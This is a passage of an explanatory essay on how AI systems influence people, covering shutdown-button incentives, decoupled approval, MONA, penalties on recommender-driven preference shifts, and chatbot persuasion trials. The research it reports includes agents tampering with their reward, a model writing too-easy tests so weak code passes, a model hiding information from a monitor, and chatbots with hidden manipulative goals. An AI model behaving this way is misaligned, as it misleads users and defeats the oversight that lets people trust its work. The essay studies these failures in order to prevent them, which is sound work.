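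If nobody presses the button, the system's utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, the utility is 10 if the system shuts down at once, 5 if it presses the button itself and 0 otherwise. No single action is consistent with these rules. If the system makes ten paperclips, somebody presses the button, so it should have shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, so it should have made paperclips. The only solution is to choose between these two actions at random, with equal probability.

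The system never destroys the button, but it does nothing half the time, so it is not very useful. It has to choose at random because Taylor's default is the system's own behaviour, so the choice and the default must agree. A default set by the designers avoids the need for randomness. If they set the chance of a press at 10 per cent, making ten paperclips scores 9 and shutting down scores 1.

A comment under Taylor's post adds the requirement that a system react to events correlated with the ignored variable without trying to influence that variable. A policy baseline can allow for this because it predicts the delicate part from what the system observes before acting.

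Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, dealt with systems that can tamper with the feedback they learn from. Their method draws two actions independently from the system's policy. The system carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other. Suppose tampering adds 100 points to whatever rating comes next. In ordinary training, those points go to the act of tampering, which becomes more likely. With *decoupled approval*, they go to an unrelated action. If *k* is the rated action, δ(*k*) its honest rating and *c* the corruption, the average update to the policy is

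E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k*)].

The last factor is always zero, so on average tampering has no effect on what the system learns.

In a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could move the blocks that recorded their ratings, an ordinary agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes. An agent trained with this method tampered in 6 per cent, the same rate as an agent that couldn't alter its own reward. A version that optimized immediate approval without separating the two actions tampered in 18 per cent.

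The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. This may be true of an assistant that puts its user in a generous mood. But if a feed makes a reader more partisan, her ratings of partisan articles rise and her ratings of other articles may fall. The corruption then depends on which article she rates, so the proof no longer applies.

Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the trusted policy is the system's own. They place *uninfluenceable* reward learning, an approach by Armstrong and others, in the same family. A system using this approach learns its reward function from what would have happened if it hadn't acted, so that it can't steer what it learns.

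### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

A more recent method chooses which paths in the diagram to cut by time instead of by subject. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to high rewards both now and later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, drops the later rewards. For each action, the agent receives only the immediate reward plus an *approval* reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for what follows.

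Their theorem states that the agent has a control incentive on the current state and its two current rewards, but not on any later state or reward. A feed trained this way has no incentive to change a reader today so that she clicks more next month. This holds even if nobody labeled her opinions as delicate, and without an estimate of what her opinions would otherwise have been.

MONA targets *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. In one of three experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA got lower measured rewards but wrote better code, as judged by tests it hadn't written. In a simulated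 loan task, a model learned to hide forbidden information from a monitor with ordinary training but not with MONA.

In the remaining test, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, then scored by pushing both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

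The approval must be based on the overseer's forecast, not on what happens. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of a model finish the loan task and basing approval on the result. The trained model learned to influence the copy, and the reward hacking returned. A path-specific objective would fail in the same way if its default depended on the action being scored.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a learned model as the overseer. The data released with the original work show reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with ideal approval, where the agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent also never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath's experiments were small pilots, mostly single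 runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely succeeds at the task has little opportunity to hack the reward, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

None of these tests measured influence on people, and MONA leaves the agent two ways to interfere with them. It doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as an answer that flatters the user or a false message that an offer ends at midnight. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by misleading the person who gives it. That person may be the user the method is supposed to protect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggest combining MONA with better oversight of single actions. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks they thought developers could still detect and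 correct.

Heath proposes recommender systems as a future test and thinks the core difficulty is making approval capture "genuine user value". Whoever approves a feed's posts has to forecast what each post will do for a reader. If the forecast includes changes in her opinions, the approver must decide which changes are good, which requires the list of good preferences that causal definitions were meant to avoid. If the forecast leaves out those changes, the feed has no incentive to change her opinions over time, but it can still change them by accident.

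## Can a recommender's effect on preferences be estimated and penalized?

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed training a model on users' past clicks to predict how a recommender would change their preferences. A company can make these predictions before deploying the recommender, then train it to avoid changes that look suspicious. This method penalizes such changes even when they are accidental, whereas a path-specific objective only removes the reward for changing preferences.

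### From clicks to preferences

A recommender's logs record each *slate*, meaning the selection of items it showed, and what the user picked. They don't record her preferences. Carroll and colleagues bridge the gap with a *choice model*, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item. They describe a user's preferences and an item by two lists of numbers, *u* and *x*. The item's value to her is *u*·*x*, the sum of the products of matching numbers. The chance that she picks *x* from a slate is then proportional to

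*s*(*x*) · e^(β *u*·*x*),

where *s*(*x*) is the share of the slate taken up by items like *x*, and β measures how consistently people pick what they value most. If two articles take up equal shares of the slate and their values differ by 1, a user with β = 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time.

The next step is to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on the logs. The network takes as input the slates a user saw and the items she picked, and it outputs a probability distribution over her preferences at the next timestep. The choice model uses that distribution and the next slate to predict her next click. Training adjusts the network until the clicks users made get a high predicted probability, and it requires no data on what their preferences were.

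The trained network can then simulate the users of an undeployed recommender. The recommender picks a slate, the network predicts the user's preferences, and the simulation samples a click from the resulting probabilities. The slate and click are added to the user's history, and the cycle repeats. Running the simulation many times gives a range of preferences the user might have at any later step.

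Existing users have already used an older recommender, which may have changed their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from her later clicks, and a third to predict how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender.

### Charging for a shift

A forecast of change doesn't show whether the change is bad, so Carroll and colleagues measure how far a recommender departs from safe shifts. Let *u*ₜ be the user's preferences at step *t* under the recommender, *v*ₜ her preferences at that step under a safe shift, and *x*ₜ the item she picks under the recommender. The distance is

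*D* = Σₜ E[*u*ₜ·*x*ₜ − *v*ₜ·*x*ₜ].

It is large if she values what she picks much more than she would have if her preferences had taken the safe course.

They use two safe shifts. In the first, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, which they call *natural preference shifts*, her preferences change as they would under a recommender that picks items at random. The random recommender approximates their ideal, which is how preferences would change for an omniscient user who could see and digest all the content there is.

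Penalizing only the distance from initial preferences would give the recommender an incentive to keep people's preferences static, as other penalties based on a starting state do. Carroll and colleagues want to avoid this because people routinely change their preferences without anything having gone wrong.

The full objective therefore subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. If *u*₀ stands for her initial preferences and *n*ₜ for her natural ones, the terms can be rearranged as

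Σₜ E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) *u*ₜ·*x*ₜ + ν₁ *u*₀·*x*ₜ + ν₂ *n*ₜ·*x*ₜ].

In the experiments, all three terms count equally, with both weights set to one third. The penalized objective therefore averages how much three versions of the user would value an item: the current user, the user who first opened the app, and the user a random feed would have produced. The recommender scores highest when it chooses items that all three would value.

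### The simulated users

Nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences to check the forecast, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In the simulation, each preference and each item is a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 if the directions match and −1 if they are opposite.

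Users start near 130 degrees. They drift towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy, and they expect future slates to resemble the latest one. Their choices are more predictable around 80 degrees and much more predictable around 270, so a recommender can get more reward from users it has moved to 270. The researchers chose this set-up so that a recommender that plans ahead would act on its incentive to manipulate.

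They generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each and used 7,500 to train the networks. To test the penalty separately from the forecasts, they first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The myopic recommenders optimized only the current step, and the others used reinforcement learning to optimize the whole period. The table gives the total value of a user's picks under three sets of preferences, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

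| Picks valued by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalized | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Her preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement and moved users' preferences into a narrow range far from where they began. Under their initial preferences, what they ended up picking would have had no value to them. With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to both safe shifts, and the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

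The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum, so a score as high as 16.05 mostly shows that the training worked. The scores of the unpenalized recommenders are more informative because those recommenders never trained on the sum. Among them, reinforcement learning scores lower than the myopic recommender, and plots of users' preferences also show it moving people further. This is some evidence that the sum can identify a manipulative recommender, at least in an environment designed to contain one.

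The penalty also reduces engagement by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalized recommender gets less engagement than even the unpenalized myopic one, at 5.71, so a company that adopted the penalty would lose a little more than it had gained by planning ahead.

### What the distance misses

Subtracting one row of the table from another gives *D*. The distance from initial preferences is 7.49 − (−0.08), or 7.57, for unpenalized reinforcement learning and 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93, for the penalized version. Unlike an ordinary distance, this one can be negative, which happens when users like their picks less than their earlier selves would have.

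Because the objective subtracts *D*, a negative distance earns a bonus. Suppose a user has lost interest in football since she joined. Showing her football again produces picks that she would earlier have valued at 0.9 but now values at 0.5, and the recommender gains from the difference. Positive and negative differences at separate steps can also cancel, so a total of zero doesn't mean her preferences followed the safe course.

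The distance also registers a change in her preferences only if it alters the value of the items she picks. Suppose preferences have two parts, football and politics. Under the safe shift she would be at (0.6, −0.8), and under the recommender she is at (0.6, 0.8), so her political taste has reversed. A football report is (1, 0), and its value is 0.6 either way, so *D* is zero as long as she picks football. The recommender would probably have had to show her political items to change her politics, and those steps would count towards the penalty, but the change adds nothing more once her feed returns to football.

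Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace this one. The angle between *u*ₜ and *v*ₜ would avoid both problems in their simulation. However, it would require an accurate estimate of all the user's preferences, including those about subjects she hasn't clicked on for months.

### Forecasts that fail where they matter

A real company would not know its users' true preferences and would not have permission to train a manipulative recommender on those users. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the test with recommenders trained on the learned model of users, and compared the model's estimates with the true values.

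| Picks valued by | Unpenalized, true | Unpenalized, estimated | Penalized, true | Penalized, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her current preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Her initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Her preferences after a random feed | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimated sum is nearly right for the penalized recommender but more than twice the true value for the unpenalized one (7.17 instead of 3.36). The model still ranks the two correctly, which is the result the researchers emphasize, and this may be enough for choosing between them. It isn't enough for an auditor with a fixed pass mark, who would wrongly pass the unpenalized recommender if the mark were 7.

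The model estimates engagement almost perfectly and initial preferences fairly well. Most of the error comes from the value after a random feed, which it estimates at 1.48 when the true value is −1.83. This accounts for about 3.3 of the 3.8 points by which the sum is too high. The model therefore predicts poorly what these users would have come to like without this recommender, which is the counterfactual that the definition of interference requires.

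Carroll and colleagues also found that their counterfactual network did somewhat worse than the others when they tested it separately. They suggest this is likely because it relies on an approximate estimate of initial preferences and has to predict behaviour under a recommender that the training data didn't contain. Yet the data suited the task unusually well, because half of the trajectories came from a recommender that showed an even mix of all content 80 per cent of the time, which is close to the random feed the network had to predict behaviour under. Few commercial logs would contain that much random content.

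### Clicks that change for other reasons

All of these estimates depend on the choice model. Carroll and colleagues think some such assumption is close to unavoidable, and note that earlier studies assumed much more by specifying the whole process by which preferences change. But different preferences can produce the same clicks. Suppose a user who picked the better of two articles 73 per cent of the time now picks it 88 per cent of the time. The gap in value between the articles may have doubled from 1 to 2, or it may still be 1 while β has doubled because she now reads the headlines before she clicks. Both explanations fit her clicks equally well, but only the first involves a change of preference.

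In the simulation, preferences differ in direction but not in strength, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. When the researchers gave the method a somewhat inaccurate β, it still estimated preferences about as well as an exact calculation based on how the simulated users actually worked. Larger errors in β worsened both the preference estimates and the click predictions, so a platform could notice from its predictions that its choice model was wrong. Choosing the wrong explanation of the rise to 88 per cent would not worsen the click predictions.

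People also click differently depending on what they think the algorithm does. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 participants listen to songs on a custom music player. The researchers told some participants that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end. The researchers assigned these descriptions at random, so differences in taste can't explain the results.

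In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour to influence real recommenders. Some skipped content they liked because they didn't want too much of it later, and several used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

This is a serious problem for forecasting the effects of a new recommender. When a platform replaces its algorithm, users may work out what the new one responds to and change their clicks accordingly, even though their tastes haven't changed. A choice model fitted under the old algorithm would then wrongly indicate a shift in preferences. Under Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's formal condition, observed choices have a causal interpretation only if each one matches the choice the person would make whenever she was given those options. A listener who ignores a song because the algorithm tracks what she plays violates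 this condition, since her choice doesn't depend only on the options in front of her.

A recommender's own learning can also look like preference change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a short-video platform in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and its overall use by 2.18 per cent. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

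Luo and colleagues think people already had a taste for celebrities, though one could also conclude that the videos created it. In their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed it to them and never collected the clicks that would have corrected the mistake. The campaign forced the recommender to show them celebrity videos, and it went on showing similar ones because people had watched them. As evidence, Luo and colleagues cite changes in the feeds after the campaign, how often people responded to what they saw, and differences between users who had previously seen little of such content and those who had seen a lot.

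The two explanations predict different click rates. If a user already had the taste, she should click on the first celebrity video about as readily as the tenth. If the videos created it, she should become more likely to click as she sees more of them, as in Holtman's panda example. Novelty and boredom would make the comparison less clear, but a platform has the data to make it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) similarly distinguishes feedback loops caused by shifting preferences from bias in the algorithm, which can arise even if preferences don't change.

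### A random feed is still a feed

Carroll and colleagues chose random slates so that the recommender couldn't steer the user. But the user still sees only a few items out of millions, and the mix depends on what people have posted. A random feed will be mostly angry if most posts are. In the simulation, the content covers every direction of the circle evenly. On a real platform, creators have spent years making whatever the old algorithm rewarded, so a random draw from their work still reflects that algorithm's influence.

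*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) examines the effects of a random feed on an Indian video platform with about 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts and kept the usual algorithm for 6 million others as a comparison group. Kalra focused mainly on "toxic" posts, which attack or threaten India's Muslim minority.

Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts on average, but exposure rose for some of them. Those who had previously seen the most toxic content saw about half as much of it as their counterparts with algorithmic feeds. Those who had seen the least saw 13 toxic posts instead of 10, because the algorithm had been filtering such posts out for them. If exposure to these posts changes anyone's preferences, the "natural" course of these users' preferences includes the effects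 of hate speech that the algorithm would have kept from them. A recommender that kept shielding them could then be penalized for it.

Many users also responded by leaving. Time on the platform fell by 35 per cent, and those who had seen the most toxic content cut back the most and reported spending more time on other apps. The preferences they would develop under a random feed therefore depend partly on rival companies' recommenders. The users who stayed were 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, so they partly compensated for what the feed no longer gave them. Both responses make it unrealistic to imagine a user who calmly absorbs an unbiased sample of everything.

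A random feed can still be a useful comparison because it is easy to define, a platform can run it, and it has no goal of its own. But it also influences people. Carroll and colleagues concede that any list of safe shifts will leave some out, so their method will penalize some harmless recommenders. The Indian experiment points to the opposite risk, that a shift on the list may not be safe.

### Do real feeds shift preferences?

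Surveys in Kalra's experiment found no difference in political attitudes between people with random and personalized feeds, and were precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that people's behaviour is hard to change and estimates that a 1 per cent cut in toxic posts viewed lowers the number shared by only 0.16 per cent. That estimate comes from a model that assumes preferences are fixed, so it can't be evidence that they are. The surveys are better evidence, but they could have missed a shift of 4.7 points, the size of the one in policy priorities on X.

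Like most experiments of its kind, the experiment is also limited because it switched an algorithm off for people who had already been using it. If an algorithm has already changed someone and the change lasts, switching it off won't reveal that effect. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had the same limitation. It replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and also found no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization.

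The X experiment is valuable because it tested switching the algorithm both on and off, and opinions shifted only when it was switched on. When Gauthier and colleagues began the study, 76 per cent of their participants were already using the algorithmic feed. When some of these users switched to the chronological feed, none of the main political measures moved by more than 1 percentage point. The researchers think this is partly because people kept following the activist accounts they had found through the algorithm.

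Both safe shifts may start from preferences that the algorithm has already shaped. If a platform reads a user's "initial" preferences from last year's logs, she may already have been on the algorithmic feed for a decade, and the measure will treat all of the feed's effects on her as part of her starting point. The network that infers earlier preferences from later clicks can go back only as far as the logs do. A random feed that begins today has the same problem, since she will still follow the accounts that the algorithm suggested.

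The field experiments suggest that a deployed feed can move some opinions by several points within weeks, but that changing the whole feed has much less effect on party loyalty and general hostility between parties. More targeted changes may do more. Gauthier and colleagues mention a study that used a browser extension to move posts on X up or down if they expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and this affected how people felt about the other side. All of these results concern survey answers about politics, so they provide little evidence about tastes in music, shopping or news, which most recommenders learn from and which the simulated users' preferences most resemble.

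In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) looked for longer-term effects in about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He used a measure called *Barrier-to-Exit*, which applies to readers whose ratings show an unusually strong interest in a category, such as thrillers, and later an unusually weak one. It adds up each reader's ratings for the category between those two points. A high total means the reader had to rate many books before her ratings showed the change. He found that the barrier rose over the two decades, even after allowing for how active each reader was.

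The trend is consistent with a recommender that made readers' tastes harder to change, but the evidence is indirect. The data contain ratings, not recommendations, and have no comparison group of readers who bought books without Amazon's suggestions. Only 50,626 of roughly 15 million users had enough ratings and a large enough change to be counted. The measure also leaves out anyone who never left a category, so any readers the recommender had trapped completely would not appear in the results.

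### Other models of changing preferences

Later theoretical work supports the basic claim of Carroll and colleagues that a recommender's designers need to model how preferences change. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a paper written partly at Meta, consider a platform that never recommends harmful content. Its users either click on a recommendation or go and find something themselves, and some of what they find is harmful. The platform wants to maximize

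*p*(click) − λ · *p*(harm),

where λ is the weight it gives to harm. Suppose a fifth of what people find for themselves is harmful. A feed that gets clicks 60 per cent of the time leads to harm in 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 per cent, of cases. A feed that gets clicks 80 per cent of the time leads to harm in only 4 per cent. The most clickable feed is also the least harmful, so λ makes no difference however large it is.

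That result depends on fixed preferences. In the other version of the model, people's tastes move towards whatever they pick. Suppose the more clickable feed gives users a taste for sensational stories, and half of what they then find for themselves is harmful. That feed leads to harm in 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, of cases, which is worse than the less clickable feed. A platform that penalized harm in its objective but ignored the change in taste would see no conflict between avoiding harm and getting clicks, and would choose the wrong feed.

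Chee and colleagues developed an algorithm that takes the change in users' tastes into account. In a simulation that began with real film ratings, it did up to 77 per cent better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. Chee and colleagues specified by hand how tastes change, whereas Carroll and colleagues learn this from data. They also used parental guidelines to decide which films were harmful. Their penalty therefore depends on a judgement about what people should watch, but it doesn't need a baseline for what users would otherwise have preferred.

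*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mathematics of learning such systems from limited data. One of its examples is a user who rates each item at *u*·*x* plus random noise, while *u* changes over time. If the changes follow a linear rule, there are guarantees on how accurately the system's behaviour can be learned from a single long record of items and ratings. A linear rule is a strong assumption about people, and it excludes a user whose taste for pandas jumps after one click.

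Two features of these systems matter even without the guarantees. First, whether the platform can infer the hidden state may depend on the inputs, which here are the items it shows. A feed containing only football provides no information about a user's politics, however many ratings she gives. Second, in simpler systems engineers can design the best estimate of the state and the best way to control it separately, but not here, because each item affects what the platform learns. A recommender penalized for estimated preference shifts might therefore lower its penalty by avoiding items that would reveal them.

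### Use by platforms

There appears to be no public account of a platform training a recommender with such a penalty. One likely reason is that the penalty could reduce engagement, and few companies would voluntarily accept even a fraction of the loss seen in the simulation.

Forecasting shifts before deployment would be much cheaper, since it needs only logs and computing power, and a platform could test the forecasts on real users. The Indian platform, which gave random feeds to 1 per cent of its users, could train the networks on everybody else's logs, forecast what the 1 per cent would click on over the following month, and compare the forecast with their actual clicks. It would have to include the users who left, because a forecast that covered only those who stayed would miss the largest effect of the random feed. A bad forecast would show that the platform couldn't use natural preference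 shifts as a baseline, though an accurate one wouldn't prove that the estimated preferences were right.

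## How large is AI influence on people in controlled experiments?

To forecast a recommender's effect on people, one needs a model of how they would have changed without it. A randomized trial replaces the model with a control group, chosen by chance, that doesn't use the system. The difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the system's average effect on a protected variable θ:

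average influence = E[θ | system] − E[θ | control].

Influence is measured relative to a control condition, so choosing a different control can change the size of the measured influence or even its sign. Field experiments on feeds run for weeks, but most trials of chatbots measure the effect of a single conversation.

### A chatbot with a hidden goal

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, reports nine studies that Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India, and each considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards, and the others exchanged at least five messages with one of two versions of the chatbot.

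Both versions had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one side. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, and told the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The flip cards also favoured one side, so the studies measure the effect of a one-sided conversation beyond that of one-sided reading. They don't show how either compares with no intervention.

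Participants who started neutral or on the favoured side counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Those who started on the other side counted as having flipped if they changed sides. Afterwards, participants could give up part of a small bonus to support a campaign group, invest in the funds or try the supplement. The table gives the share who did each of these things, calculated from the published counts for the three countries combined.

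| Outcome | Flip cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
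| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers report these differences as odds ratios. In finance, 99 card readers strengthened their belief and 489 didn't, which gives odds of 0.20. For the chatbot with only a hidden goal, the numbers were 269 and 376, which gives odds of 0.72. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.5.

On health, the same chatbot strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did (odds ratio 0.73, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. The researchers also note that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

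The cards seem to explain much of the result. The chatbot strengthened beliefs in 42 per cent of cases in finance and 50 per cent in health, while the cards did so in 17 per cent and 58 per cent. The chatbot's odds ratio is therefore far lower in health, even though it strengthened beliefs slightly more often there. Comparing the raw percentages between finance and health isn't fair either, because the tasks differed. But a developer who wanted a low influence score could get one by writing better cards.

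The studies also show that an average effect reveals little about the methods that produced it. In the policy conversations, a language model acting as judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot told to use them and 8.8 per cent of replies from the other. Yet the statistical tests found no difference in how effectively the two chatbots changed beliefs about policy. A definition by effect therefore would not distinguish between them, although a law against manipulative techniques would.

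The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and little money was at stake. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the combined percentages may not describe any one country well.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first posted in June) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Some talked with an AI model. As baselines, others talked with a human persuader, and a control group had a neutral chat with ChatGPT about something non-political.

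The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000.

AI moved agreement by about 13 points compared with the neutral chat. It moved agreement by 8.2 points more than the ordinary workers did, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the gap was still 4.1 points. Each number measures AI's influence against a different baseline, so a definition that compares a system with a human doing the same job has to specify how good the human is.

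The researchers also tested an AI that had to write replies of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters did. It was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Measured against those debaters, its influence is zero, although it moved people nearly 10 points further than the neutral chat did. The car-selling system that uses only a salesman's tricks would likewise have zero influence if the baseline were a human salesman.

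Speed and length probably mattered because they let the AI make more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation on average, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the human and AI conditions, persuasion was greater where conversations contained more claims, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. Participants were poor at telling the two apart, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

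The final experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI, a canvasser or the neutral chatbot. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with the neutral chatbot.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people rated the positions again. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be chance. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

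A single conversation can change people's views a lot at first but have only a small effect by the following year. Even the initial effect may be hard to reproduce outside paid studies, because few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes arguing with an unfamiliar chatbot about a policy they hadn't asked about. However, people who already trust a chatbot might be easier to persuade.

### Moral judgments after two weeks

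A much smaller trial seems to contradict this decay. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the event again. In four rounds the chatbot tried to change their judgment of the event, and in the other four it chatted about harmless topics such as cats and dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all the events again.

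The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an event above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. Ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings it tried to raise went from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though this result comes from only 26 people. The control ratings hardly changed on average.

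According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the baseline makes this doubtful. Someone who gives an unusually high or low rating one day will tend to give a less extreme one next time, whatever happens in between. This *regression to the mean* doesn't show up in the control average because falls from high ratings and rises from low ones cancel out.

To address this, Teng and colleagues split the control events by starting rating. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had changed where the chatbot argued but not where it chatted, so the immediate effect remains after this check. Two weeks later, however, the high control ratings had also fallen, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this stability as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two groups had narrowed, so the fall from 7.5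 to 6.8 overstates the lasting effect.

Using small talk as the baseline has another problem. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, but five minutes of balanced discussion about a nepotistic manager might also make people's judgments less extreme. A third group that discussed the events with an impartial chatbot would show how much of the change came from persuasion.

The trial is weak evidence about values. Participants changed their ratings of particular events, but the overall effect on how much punishment they thought the offenders deserved had disappeared by the follow-up. Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because the participants rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is an indirect test, since people can like a chatbot and still notice its influence.

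### Knowledge as the only difference

A trial can also give both groups a manipulative chatbot and vary what people know about it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation and explained the incentives behind them. The beliefs of people who saw the labels shifted 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of those who didn't.

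This comes close to the European Commission's comparison between what people decide and what they would have decided if they had been fully aware of the influences on them. But the labels may have lowered people's trust in the chatbot as well as informing them. Participants who saw the labels also judged the chatbot less ethical and less reliable, and people who stop trusting an adviser may ignore its good advice as well as its tricks. We therefore can't treat the 78 per cent as the share of the influence that depended on people being unaware of it.

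### Real conversations without a control group

In *Who's in Charge?*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million everyday conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion: false beliefs about reality, value judgments that don't reflect the person's own values, and actions that go against those values. For each, they separated the *potential* for distortion, such as a user who hands her moral decisions to Claude, from *actualized* distortion, such as a user who says she regrets following its advice.

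Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It was rarer for value judgments and actions. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent. The researchers found signs that beliefs had been distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations and that actions had been distorted in 0.018 per cent. They found no such signs for value judgments.

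The study shows that some people use Claude as a moral judge. In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for value distortion, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude often confidently judged someone's character, and users rarely pushed back.

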